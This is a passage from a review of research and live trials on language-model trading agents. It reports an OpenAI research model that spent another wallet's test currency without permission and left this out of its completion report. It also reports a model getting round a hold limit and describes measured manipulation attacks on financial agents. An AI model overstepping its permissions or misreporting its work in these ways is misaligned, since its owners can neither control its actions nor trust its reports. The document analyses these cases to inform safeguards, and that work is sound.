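The large increase came when the model could choose again after a loss. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at the first loss. Again, this may be partly because a player who loses $70 of $100 can't cover another $70 bet. In a repeat of the fixed-stake test, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games, so part of the gap there came from the 44 games in which it didn't bet.

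Goals had a separate effect in a second game, where models chose between leaving safely and three gambles that all lost money on average. Inviting models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent, while telling them to maximise their reward did not raise it. Models that set their own targets raised them during play in almost half the games, so the target did not work as a stopping point.

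The word "addiction" in the title refers only to behaviour that matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as betting more after a loss. Lee and colleagues do not suggest that the models feel a craving. The models were small or are now old, and they differed so much that the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. Every bet in the game was a bad one, so freedom to vary the bet size could only do harm, whereas a trading agent with useful information might need to vary its positions. The experiments still give a reason to set position sizes with a formula outside the model, ideally one that shrinks them after losses, and to let only the owner change the target. Explicitly telling the models to maximise expected value, the average result over many bets, also narrowed the gap between fixed and free betting, but it did not replace the other controls.

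### When an agent's information is false

A trading agent depends on outside data and records of its own trades. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) falsified these one at a time in a backtest covering one October. The agents started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 large American shares. One agent chose its own tools and steps, and another followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The table gives their returns for the month.

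| What the researchers falsified | Agent choosing its own steps | Agent following fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.8% | about +1% |
| News reports | +5.3% | +5.8% |
| Its instructions, by reversing market signals | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| Its saved trading history | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Its current holdings | +9.8% | −61.0% |

False reports about holdings had the most instructive effect. At every step, the fixed-step agent received a report that it still owned shares, so it kept selling. Because the account allowed short selling, the agent built up a short position several times the size of the account while prices were rising. The other agent received reports that it owned none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose only because the stock's price did. An owner who looked only at the return would have thought the agent was doing well, although its largest holding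 had grown to 63 per cent of the account.

Knight Capital's router had a similar fault. A hard limit that reads positions from the broker's records would have stopped both agents.

*TradeTrap* covers a single month in which the market rose, which is too short to measure skill. The fixed-step agent earned more when given false news than in the runs with nothing falsified. The backtest also left out trading costs. After the researchers reversed the first agent's instructions, its trades rose from 47 to 391. If those trades averaged $1,000 and cost 10 basis points each, the total cost of $391 would have turned the agent's $45 gain into a loss of almost $350.

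People may also try to manipulate an agent by what they write to it. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works on ten models across 31 simulated financial tasks, five of which concerned securities. They made 856 attempts to get the models to break a rule and judged success by changes to the simulated firm's records, so improper text alone did not count. The average success rate ranged from 6.7 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50 per cent against Qwen3-Max.

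Those averages understate the risk, because an attacker who fails once can try another approach. When Yang and colleagues tried eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, at least one technique worked on 26 per cent of the weaknesses with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 86 per cent with Qwen3-Max. Separate safety models used to screen requests either missed attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. Newer versions have since replaced most of the ten models tested, so the range between them is more informative than any one score. That range suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that even the best of these models should not have been allowed to move money without an outside check.

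An agent can also react badly to a false report that nobody aimed at it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three recent models a position of 300 shares and a series of market situations. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw it, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the position.

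The models differed more on real hoaxes. All three sold everything on a version of the fake press release that briefly wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 2000. On a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 per cent of decisions, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held, usually with a note that the news needed confirming. Such caution is valuable, but it failed on the headline and the press release. Requiring a second, independent source before the agent may act on news would have stopped any model from trading on the headline.

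Wang and Saxena also examined 15 published designs for trading agents. Seven had public code, and none of the seven enforced a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the language model. None could send orders to a broker either, so they were research prototypes. A hobbyist who connects one to a brokerage account has to build these limits into the operating layer.

### Several agents in one market

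One agent's mistake mostly affects its owner, but agents that make the same mistake at the same time can move the price against all their owners, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared the remaining behaviour. This was more similar among more capable models, even when different companies had made them. Mixing models therefore gave limited protection. Averaging over any number of them could remove only about half of the variation in a single model's remaining behaviour, because the other half was common to them all.

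Language models acting alike helped when their information was true. In a simulated market, replacing traders who bought and sold at random with language models kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every agent the same comments, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily they followed instructions. Agents in a real market don't receive a reliable figure for the true value.

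It is less clear whether language models form bubbles, in which traders push a price far above what the asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave language models a classic experiment in which people often produce bubbles even though they know the asset's value. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's do. Wang and Saxena cite another simulation in which language-model traders did form bubbles while connected by a simulated social network. Even if models trade sensibly when they know an asset's value, they may not do so when they influence one another.

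Trading programs can also learn to avoid competing without any agreement between them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated informed traders that learned by trial and error from their own profits. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. In some cases, they learned that aggressive trading provoked the others to do the same. In others, they stopped making aggressive trades after some bad luck, and all of them held back because they learned by the same method. Regulators would find either pattern hard to prosecute under rules that require evidence of an agreement. The result may not carry over to today's language-model agents, which usually do not retrain on their own profits.

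Wang and Saxena's simulation shows how a rule that protects one account can harm many. They built a market for one company's shares, worth $100 each, and filled it with agents that behaved as the three models had in their tests. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline pushed the price down by at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in every run. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares never started in the headline runs, because the price fell over several minutes and the average price used to set the permitted band fell with it.

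The researchers compared two responses to a loss of 3 per cent. One stopped the agent from trading, and the other, a stop-loss, sold the shares. Stopping the agents kept them from deepening a crash that had begun elsewhere. The stop-loss caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. An automatic freeze on new orders after a sudden price drop cut the average fall after the fake headline from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

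These results depend on the market's design. The share's true value normally stayed at $100, so anyone who held on got their money back. Wang and Saxena also tested a case in which the true value fell by 8 per cent, and owners whose agents could keep selling still did worse than those who held. But the agents had not borrowed to buy their shares, and an owner who has borrowed may not be able to wait. The number of agents needed for a crash also varied. When each agent made decisions at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13 per cent of headline runs and 600 agents did in 97 per cent. It took proportionally more agents to crash a deeper market.

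### Spending from someone else's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency it had no permission to use while working on a programming task. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) summarises the company's account, published that October. The model's task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and put its contracts (small programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Adding contracts to Sepolia costs a small fee in test currency, which has no market value. OpenAI had not given the model a wallet with funds or permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

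The model first tried to get free test currency and failed. It then searched 362 addresses whose secret keys anyone could work out from publicly known phrases, found one with enough test currency, and paid the fee from it. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, which includes the question of whether this was ethical. The model decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and worthless, and went ahead. It reported the task complete without mentioning whose money had paid for it. OpenAI found out three months later, on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

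OpenAI concluded that the model had replaced the account holder's permission with its own judgement about likely harm. Whether an action is permitted is separate from whether it causes harm. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 budget can also access its owner's savings. If it borrows $2,000 from the savings for an hour to prevent a liquidation and then returns the money, the owner loses nothing, but the agent has used money without authority. If it loses $400 on a permitted purchase, it has done harm while staying within its mandate.

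If an agent acts whenever it expects no harm, its safety depends on its predictions being correct. The model was right that the test currency had no value, but if it had mistaken the real Ethereum network for the practice one, the same reasoning would have led it to spend someone's real money. It did not need to predict whether it had permission, because the answer was in its instructions. Leaving the spending out of the report made matters worse, since nobody could object to a decision they did not know about.

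The model had no funded wallet, but it found keys elsewhere that could let it spend money, which OpenAI might not have expected. The company responded by adding safeguards to cut off live internet access in such cases. The equivalent for a trading agent is to restrict which accounts and addresses its software can reach, as well as which ones it has a password for.

Unlike Apollo's test, this task does not appear to have been designed to tempt the model. But it is a single episode, with no count of similar tasks that models completed properly, so it can't show how often this happens. OpenAI also removed the amount from the published report.

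### What a laboratory cannot show

A language model has no money of its own to lose, so pretend stakes may affect its decisions less than they affect people's. They matter more after the decision, because in most of these experiments an order simply went through at the stated price or moved the price according to a formula. Of the 80 studies whose results Xia and colleagues could compare, only 50 reported dividing their data by date to keep later information out of earlier decisions, and 48 reported steps to avoid choosing only companies that had survived.

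Results can also depend on the prompt the testers choose. When Wang and Saxena told their agents what sort of investor they were trading for, DeepSeek agents sold on the fake headline in 67 per cent of decisions, down from 100 per cent, because those acting for long-term and value investors did not sell. A published failure rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and an owner who writes a different mandate may get a better or worse result.

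A model may recognise the test. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false news message that named Barack Obama, posted from a hacked Associated Press account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the message a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 per cent. It had apparently memorised the event, which would not help it against a new hoax. Backtests have the same problem if the model's training data covers the trading period, because that data may show which shares rose.

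Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would with real money. OpenAI's model used the fact that the test currency was worthless as a reason to spend it. With real currency, it might have stopped or found another reason, and a test on a practice network cannot show which.

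## Live trials: AI models given trading accounts

### What a model already knows about the past

A backtest runs a trading method on past prices to see how it would have done. The result can mislead when a model's training data covers the test period, as Gemini's apparent memory of a 2013 hoax showed. A Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, when share prices crashed at the start of the pandemic. The model's training data would already include the crash. Researchers call this problem look-ahead bias. With an ordinary trading program, they can usually remove it by checking the dates on the data they supply, but they cannot remove what a language model learned in training.

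Hindsight can inflate a backtest's profits even if the model remembers no prices. Suppose a researcher gives a model trained in 2024 a chip maker's accounts from early 2022 and asks whether to buy its shares. If the company became famous for its AI chips in 2023, the model has read about that success many times. This may influence its answer, and therefore the backtest's profit, even if its written reasons refer only to the accounts.

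*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) mentions several partial remedies, such as hiding companies' names and checking whether a model has seen the test data. Hiding names also removes knowledge that an agent would normally use, and the model may still recognise a very large company from its financial accounts. Testing a new model only on dates after its training data ends leaves little history to test on.

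A live trial avoids the problem because the model can't have read about tomorrow's prices. But collecting a year of evidence takes a year, and researchers can't rerun the same market with a different prompt. Only the prices have to be live, and many trials use paper trading, in which the money is pretend and orders usually go through at the quoted price.

### Alpha Arena's first season

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade for just over a fortnight without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up of this contest, called Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts track an asset's price, have no expiry date and let traders bet on a rise or a fall with leverage.

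Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes, statistics calculated from past prices, and the state of its account. It got no news and no history of its earlier decisions, apart from the details of its open positions. It could open, hold or close a position, but not add to one. Each model chose its position sizes and leverage, and had to state a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition under which it would abandon the plan.

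One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows the risk this allowed. On 19 October its account was worth $10,259, and it already held about $12,400 of the cryptocurrency XRP. It then bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000, which brought its total holdings to 7.7 times the account. In its reasoning, the model called this "calculated exposure". The stop-loss was only 1.5 per cent below the purchase price, but reaching it would have cost about $1,030, a tenth of the account. Claude reviewed the position 443 times in under 16 hours and held it each time. The position closed automatically when bitcoin reached the profit target, after a rise of 2.75 per cent that earned about $1,840.

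Shortly before that sale, Claude's account stood at $12,296. By the end of the contest on 3 November it had fallen 53 per cent from there. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
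| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six lost about 30 per cent of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63 per cent.

Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill, partly because the rankings changed from one run to another. Qwen also consistently took the largest positions in Nof1's runs, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini, and large bets often win short contests even without skill. Nof1 had told the models to tie position size to confidence, so overconfidence led directly to larger bets. Qwen reported the highest confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence appeared unrelated to results.

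Small changes to the prompt affected the models more than Nof1 expected. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in reverse despite a note explaining the order, which makes a falling price look like a rising one. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same amount also led to inconsistent decisions. Nof1 fixed both problems by rewriting the prompt, but an owner who writes their own prompt might not notice such problems until the agent has lost money.

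In another test, Nof1 let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose "hold" at most three times in a row. The model used a different command to record a new trading plan, which reset the count, and then went back to holding. The rule limited a command but didn't change what the agent did, so a limit on an agent's trading should apply to the resulting position or loss.

### Technology shares, with four sets of instructions

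Nof1 later ran a round on American technology shares, with four contests that lasted two weeks. Eight models each received $10,000 per contest, though ThinkAdvisor does not say whether this money was real. Across the contests, the models had to trade on a variety of signals, trade defensively, react to their rivals' results, and use high leverage. Together, the 32 accounts lost about a third of their value, and only 6 finished in profit.

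The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Even if both models predict prices equally well, this difference affects their returns because each trade incurs fees and slippage. If each trade were worth $5,000 and these costs were 5 basis points, 1,418 trades would cost $3,545, more than a third of the account, and 158 trades would cost $395.

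The 32 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same eight models produced them all, trading the same type of share. One bad fortnight for technology companies could have hurt every model that bet on rising prices. ThinkAdvisor does not compare the losses with a share index, so it is unclear how much came from the market and how much from the models' decisions.

### The other live trials

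Four research trials tested similar agents with different money, markets and limits. In the most recent, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) from HKU Business School in Hong Kong, ten models traded currencies, precious metals and an American share index. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in four agent designs, in a contest called Agent Market Arena. LiveTradeBench (Yu and colleagues) compared 21 models on American shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections.

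| Trial | Money | Length | Limits on the agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Real, $10,000 each | Just over two weeks, October to November 2025 | Six cryptocurrencies, a stated exit plan, no adding to positions | Six models |
| Alpha Arena, American shares | $10,000 per contest, not stated whether real | Two weeks | Technology shares | Eight models under four sets of instructions |
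| Hong Kong trial | $100,000 each, not stated whether real | Six weeks from April 2026 | The same leverage settings for every model | Ten models |
| AI-Trader | Unclear | Over five weeks for shares and two for cryptocurrency, October to November 2025 | No purchases beyond the available cash | Six models and a market index |
| Agent Market Arena | Pretend | Two months, August to September 2025 | One decision a day on each of four assets | Five models in four designs, and simply holding the asset |
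| LiveTradeBench | Pretend | 50 trading days, August to October 2025 | No borrowing or short selling | 21 models in two markets |

AI-Trader's money is unclear because Fan and colleagues write of "real economic consequences" but also of the "current simulated time".

In the Hong Kong trial, returns ranged from a gain of 9.9 per cent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 per cent for DeepSeek. Kimi and Seed, two other Chinese models, also did well. The school's summary lists Qwen as the best performer in one place and Kimi in another. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the larger losses.

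AI-Trader is more informative about profit because it compares each model's return with a market index. On American shares, three of the six models beat an index fund that gained 1.9 per cent, and the best, MiniMax-M2, gained 9.6 per cent. None beat the index on Chinese shares. In cryptocurrency, only DeepSeek V3.1 beat the index, losing 12.2 per cent while the index lost 14.3 per cent. Overall, the models beat the index in 4 of 18 cases, so an owner would usually have done better by buying the index.

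The results of the trial don't support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that agents can consistently beat buying and holding. Tesla's shares gained 46.9 per cent during the trial, and the best agent made 40.8 per cent. On bitcoin, 2 of the 20 combinations of model and design beat holding. The agents did better on BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell 6.9 per cent, but an agent can beat a falling share by staying out of it. The trial's measure of returns also has a problem, because under the published formula an agent that answers "hold" earns nothing that day, although the answer is supposed to leave its existing position in place.

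In LiveTradeBench, all 21 models earned between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent on American shares, which suggests a rising market. Only 4 made money on Polymarket, and the worst lost 58 per cent. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 34 per cent on Polymarket, so an owner would have learned little about how it would perform in one market from its record in the other.

Four of the six trials ran between August and November 2025, so they tested agents on some of the same events. On 10 October, for example, American technology shares fell sharply after President Trump threatened large tariffs on Chinese goods. Every model in LiveTradeBench lost money that day. In AI-Trader, DeepSeek found the threat in a search and cut its technology holdings from about 99 to 70 per cent of its portfolio, which reduced its loss. Two weeks later, the same model missed a rally in Chinese shares after relying on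 a single unchecked news report. These two decisions are weak evidence of how well it would trade in future.

### Do the models trade too much?

In Nof1's early tests, the models took many profits that were smaller than the fees, and trading costs accounted for most of the result. Nof1 then changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades and to require an exit plan. It also introduced leverage, which makes fees a smaller part of the result only by making gains and losses larger.

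Comparisons between models are less clear. In Hong Kong, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades. DeepSeek and Claude lost heavily, and Gemini had one of the larger drawdowns. But Grok, with only about 200 trades, did not finish among the top three, which made between 500 and 800. On American shares in AI-Trader, the two least active models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5, returned less than the index, while the most active, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat it.

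LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena leave trading costs out of their formulas for returns, so neither can show how much frequent trading costs. LiveTradeBench does include a useful test of whether an agent's latest decisions improve its returns. Yu and colleagues recalculated each day's return as if the agent still held the portfolio it had chosen several days earlier. If the newer decisions were useful, this delay should lower returns. Longer delays lowered returns by about 2 per cent on Polymarket, but a two-day delay raised returns on shares by 0.03 per cent. Daily trading in shares therefore added almost nothing on average, even before costs.

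The trials support the view that these models often trade more than their forecasts justify, but do not show how many trades the models should make. Trading frequency also depends on how often the agent is set up to make a decision, so an owner can reduce costs by running it less often and setting a hard limit on orders, without waiting for a better model.

### Does better reasoning bring better trading?

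The Hong Kong researchers, Fan and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all report that models with strong scores on general tests did not trade correspondingly well. Yu and colleagues compared each model's returns with its place on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes on chatbots' answers. The correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

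With 21 models, chance alone gives a correlation stronger than about 0.43, positive or negative, one time in twenty. Neither result is that strong. The result for shares is also compatible with a moderate benefit from better general ability, which a 50-day trial would easily miss. Yu and colleagues add that models built for extended reasoning did no better than others, but one of them, OpenAI's o3, had the second-highest return on shares.

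Short trials also produce large gaps between equally skilled traders. In the Hong Kong trial, the best model finished 25 percentage points ahead of the worst. If ten equally skilled traders traded independently for six weeks, each with a volatility of 24 per cent a year, the gap between the best and worst would on average be about as large. Leveraged accounts can easily be that volatile. The earlier calculations showed that it usually takes years of results to distinguish even a good strategy from luck.

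The design of a trading agent can matter more than the model it uses. In Agent Market Arena, GPT-4.1 gained 40.8 per cent on Tesla with one agent design and lost 38.7 per cent with another. A third design, which combined the opinions of 16 simulated specialists, gave the same return to a hundredth of a per cent with all five models, so changing the model apparently changed none of its trades. Qian and colleagues treat this as robustness, but a design that gives the same result with every model can't be used to tell which model reasons best.

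Better models seem to improve at some of the forecasting that trading depends on. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, tests ten models on predicting company earnings, giving them company accounts, analysts' forecasts, economic data and up to ten web searches. Its head, Doug Clinton, told Bloomberg that the models tend to improve with each release. ChatGPT predicted the direction correctly 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. But most large American companies beat analysts' forecasts in a typical quarter, so always predicting a beat would also score well above half.

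None of these trials includes a model released since the Hong Kong trial began in April 2026, although the next section describes a replay comparison of frontier models that gives some further evidence. The results so far are a good reason not to raise an agent's budget just because its model tops a general ranking, but they don't justify concluding that more capable models will never trade better.

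### Would professional data help?

Public contests give models far fewer resources than professional traders have. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, argues that an agent from one of these contests should do better inside a good hedge fund, which would give it private research and better execution. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, similarly says that a model needs sophisticated software and data around it to have any chance of making money. Azhang has a commercial interest in this view, since Nof1 is building a system for customers to create their own trading agents.

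Better execution would help an agent that trades often, because every trade would cost less. Professional data is less certain to help. According to Azhang, current models do not correctly weight the many things that move a share price, such as analysts' ratings and purchases by company insiders. More data could lead such a model to trade more without improving its forecasts. Giving one model the same budget with and without professional data would test this, but the contests have not included that comparison.

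Moran counted 11 contests, and at least one model made money in each. Luck alone would produce roughly the same result. If eight models each had an independent 30 per cent chance of a profit, at least one would make money 94 per cent of the time. The median model, which is a better guide to typical performance, made money in only two of the 11 contests. Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market, so a contest in which the models lose money does not show that they are worse than people.

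Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, is harsher in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a post on the blog magis. Izydorczyk finds the results so far indistinguishable from chance. One explanation is that quantitative funds keep their methods secret, so those methods are missing from the models' training data. Izydorczyk also expects anyone who finds a profitable AI strategy to keep quiet about it. Public contests would then understate how well the best private systems trade, but nobody outside those funds can check by how much.

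Large firms use language models mostly for tasks other than trading. JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny have applied AI to many such tasks, but the industry still generally wants a person involved when real money is traded. Intelligent Alpha goes further and runs a fund that language models drive. ThinkAdvisor doesn't give the fund's returns or say how far people can overrule the models, so the example shows that some professionals are willing to delegate to models, but not how well this works.

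### Project Vend: a shop with a budget

It is easier to judge whether an agent spends money well in a shop than in a market. If it buys an item for $20 and sells it for $15, it has lost $5 whatever happens next. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began an experiment called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and suggested limits on how much stock to order.

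Claudius could decide what to sell and at what price. It tried a pre-order service for unusual goods, and stocked tungsten cubes after an employee asked for one. But it often quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and its largest loss came from buying many of them and selling them below cost. It also accepted too many bad deals, giving discount codes to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius passed up the profit and said only that it would keep the request in mind. It announced an end to the discounts after an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for them, but brought them back within days.

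Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase, after the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 and expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still needed a person to pay suppliers. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most useful changes, but it changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period, so their separate effects are hard to tell.

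Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. A second copy of a trading agent's model may well be just as lenient when checking the agent's orders.

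The two agents also came close to making an illegal trade. An employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. The chief executive drew up terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, and dropped the plan only when another employee mentioned a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. A spending limit would not have blocked the trade, because the contract was worth only $260.

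Customers who tried to exploit the agent remained a problem. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the newsroom machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

Andon Labs has since tried a larger budget in a separate experiment. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a San Francisco shop with two employees. After about five months, just over $60,000 remained and the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment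 law.

The experiment has probably cost more than the remaining balance suggests. Rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over five months, and the AI model cost about another $20,000. Together these would use up nearly all of the missing $40,000 and the $20,000 in sales, leaving almost nothing for wages and stock, so some of the costs were presumably paid with money from elsewhere. Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease, which commits it to $270,000 in rent, nearly three times Luna's budget.

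## Operating records from thousands of trading agents

The live trials gave each model only one or a few accounts, so it was hard to tell the effect of a setting from luck. DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that builds AI trading systems on blockchains, has run two much larger systems. DX Terminal Pro had 3,505 agents trading real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Its successor, DXAP, opened in June for trading leveraged cryptocurrency contracts, mostly with pretend money.

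*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the DXRG team built and tested the first system. The team's *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports the record of the second. The team argues that the operating layer around the model determines an agent's behaviour more than the model's reasoning or the owner's written strategy does.

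### 3,505 vaults and 12 tokens

Each user of DX Terminal Pro deposited ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a vault. The vault was a blockchain program that held the money while an agent traded it. DXRG (2026) announced early on that more than 1,500 traders had deposited $6.1 million. DXRG had warned them that the agents might act unpredictably. The agents could buy only 12 different tokens, all memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes or online fashions and have no earnings behind them.

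About every five minutes, the model received market prices, the vault's holdings, its recent decisions and the user's instructions. It then had to buy, sell or do nothing. Every agent used Qwen3-235B with the same prompt template, and DXRG changed neither during the event. Differences between agents therefore came mainly from users' instructions and the vaults' trading histories. This design is good for studying settings, but it cannot show that they matter more than the choice of model.

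Users set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write strategies in ordinary language, pause the agent or close the vault, but they could not pick individual trades.

| Decision | What controlled it |
|---|---|
| Buy, sell or wait, and which token | The model, guided by the sliders and written strategies |
| How much to spend | The model, up to a maximum trade size that software enforced |
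| Acceptable price | Software, which blocked trades above a set slippage |
| Buying a newly launched token | The model, but software capped each purchase for the first 50 minutes |
| Withdrawing money or changing the settings | The user |

The agent's software accessed the vault through an "operator" role that could swap tokens but could not withdraw funds, change the settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call other programs. A hidden message that took control of the model could have caused bad trades, but it could not have made the agent send the ether to a stranger, as Lobstar Wilde did.

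The role did not protect the vault's value. Users could let a single trade use up to 100 per cent of the available ether and accept slippage of up to 50 per cent, and at those limits one permitted swap could lose half the ether's value.

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of valid submitted trades settled. That figure excludes orders that the checks rejected, so it measures how well the software completed acceptable orders but is little help in judging how often the model produced them.

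### Invented rules and a misplaced fee warning

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. It compared versions on 3,000 recorded situations and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label the reasons agents gave for their decisions.

In early tests, agents cited a nonexistent rule, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57 per cent of sell decisions. The prompt included each agent's earlier decisions, so an invented rule could reappear as an apparent precedent. After DXRG removed wording that sounded like law, added that past decisions were not binding, and prohibited invented rules and thresholds, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

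Agents continued to make things up after the system went live. The September paper reports fabrications in 13.3 per cent of trades at first and 6.1 per cent three weeks later. For decisions to wait, the rate was 41 to 54 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the earlier test, which covered different decisions. Still, an owner should not assume that rewording a prompt has ended the problem.

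One sentence in the prompt warned agents that every swap cost 2.3 per cent. When the sentence was in the eighth paragraph, agents cited it in 3 per cent of their reasoning traces. DXRG moved it to the first paragraph, without changing its wording, the model or the market, and the figure rose to 74 per cent. Fees had also become the leading reason in 32.5 per cent of decisions to wait. DXRG brought that below 10 per cent by presenting the fee alongside the tokens' usual daily price moves of 10 to 50 per cent.

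Buying and then selling a token cost about 4.6 per cent, so some of that reluctance was sensible. DXRG's tests measured whether agents followed their settings and invested promptly, but not whether the extra trades made money.

DXRG had suggested figures for how often agents should wait at each activity level. It meant them as a loose guide, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at the highest activity setting traded in 8.3 per cent of turns, less than the 10.7 per cent at the middle setting. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order. Similarly, some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly that share and kept trading to maintain it.

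Agents also misread the rules of the contest. DXRG periodically removed the smallest token and compensated its holders with a share of the leading one. In a test, a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its removal, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding it could have paid more. Putting the explanation of the payout before the price data raised the share of capital agents invested from 42.9 to 78 per cent.

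### Herding in a market of copies

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but each purchase raised the price and trading volume that other agents received in their next prompts. Selling spread in the same way. In the largest selling episode, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median of 9.5 seconds between sales.

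Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The 300,000 or so recorded actions average about 100 every ten minutes, spread over at most 12 tokens, so ten sales of one token would not be rare even without herding. The overlap between vaults' holdings also rose during the event, from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical, but some increase was likely anyway because DXRG kept removing tokens. The FEET episode is stronger evidence of herding, since nearly half the active vaults made the same purchase within an hour.

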